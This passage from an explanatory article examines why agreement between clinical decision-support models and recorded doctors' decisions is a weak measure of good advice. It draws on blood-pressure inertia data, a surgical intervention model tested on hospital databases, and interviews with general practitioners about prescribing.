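Scoring a method by its agreement with the records has the same defect. In the Spanish study, software that never suggested a change would have matched the doctors' decisions for 49.3% of the patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. Software that suggested intensifying treatment for all of them would have matched the decisions for at most 50.7%. The scores are almost the same, although the first program would suggest no change for any patient who had missed the target.

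Leaving a prescription unchanged is not always a mistake. In the same study, blood pressure fell in both groups, and the fall was not significantly smaller in patients whose treatment stayed the same. Some of these patients may have had an unusually high reading at the first visit, or done better under closer follow-up. Inertia was clearly worse for cholesterol, with LDL cholesterol falling by 15.5 mg/dL less when treatment did not change. Across all three conditions, patients whose doctors did not change treatment were 9 percentage points more likely to remain uncontrolled. A method trained on such records can't distinguish the sensible decisions to wait from the others unless someone labels them.

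### Agreement with recorded decisions

Some researchers compare a model's suggested changes with what doctors did. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond static risk scores*, built a model that simulates how a patient's condition develops in the days before surgery under different interventions, such as a change of medication, physiotherapy, nutritional support or another time for the procedure. The model runs 50 simulations for each option, then ranks the options by weighing fewer complications against the burden of the intervention. The burden term is similar to distance in a counterfactual search because it favours doing less when the benefit is equal.

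The team took 2,400 patients with recorded interventions and outcomes from MIMIC-IV, a US hospital database. Among those with good outcomes, the model's suggestion matched the doctors' decision in 76.2% of cases. Agreement was 81.3% for medication, 69.5% for physiotherapy and nutrition, and 64.8% for the timing of procedures. In a second sample of 1,800 patients, from the eICU-CRD database, overall agreement was 71.8%. The figures are approximate, since the average of the three categories, weighted by size, is 73.6% rather than 76.2%.

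This agreement may not show that the model gives sensible advice, even when the count includes only patients with good outcomes, whose treatment apparently worked. Those patients might have done equally well, or better, with a different treatment. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients got the treatment a model suggests, and 200 got something else.

| Effect of the suggested treatment | Good outcomes among the 800 who got it | Good outcomes among the 200 who did not | Agreement among all good outcomes |
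|---|---|---|---|
| It harms patients | 640 (80%) | 190 (95%) | 77% |
| It makes no difference | 680 (85%) | 170 (85%) | 80% |
| It helps patients | 720 (90%) | 130 (65%) | 85% |

Agreement is high in every row, mainly because most doctors' decisions already matched the model's output. Even a harmful treatment reaches 77% agreement. The agreement figure leaves out everyone who did badly, so to detect the harm we would have to compare the outcomes of the 800 with those of the 200, and account for confounding by indication.

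Li and colleagues state that their figure does not estimate benefit. They also estimate that a rule of always suggesting medication would agree with doctors 60 to 65% of the time, though they did not test this. If they are right, most of the agreement reflects how common medication changes are. Similarly, software that always suggested piperacillin/tazobactam alone would match 46% of the prescriptions in the antibiotic records behind the KINBIOTICS project.

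The surgical study also provides little information about the size of changes, because its model describes a medication change only by the drug and whether the dose goes up or down. A doctor who raised a dose by a quarter could therefore count as agreeing with a model that would have doubled it.

### What the records leave out

Aubert and colleagues point out that pharmacy records do not give the reason for a change in blood pressure drugs. Doctors also prescribe some of these drugs for heart failure or irregular heartbeat, so a patient with low blood pressure may seem to get more treatment for no reason. A patient who stops collecting tablets can look like one whose doctor reduced the dose.

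Hospital data also often omit the reasons for treatment decisions. Li and colleagues list patient preferences, social circumstances and operating room logistics among the influences on decisions before surgery that often go unrecorded. They think this explains why agreement was lowest for the timing of procedures. For example, a model's recommendation to operate on Tuesday may be right for the patient but differ from what the hospital did because no operating room was free until Thursday.

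The records also omit the options that a doctor considered and rejected. We would need these to tell whether doctors prefer small changes, so researchers have to ask about them. In *General practitioners’ perspectives, preferences, and practices in prescribing antihypertensive medication*, some doctors explained that they start with a barely effective dose to see whether the patient tolerates it, planning to raise it before they consider a second drug. Another doctor said that patients would sooner double their lisinopril, from 10 to 20 mg, than have one more pill to swallow. A third leaves little room for discussion and tells patients that a combination works better.

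Suppose two patients go from 10 to 20 mg of lisinopril on the same day. One doctor raised the dose because it was the smallest change, and the other recommended adding a second drug but raised the dose when the patient refused. The patients' pharmacy records are identical.
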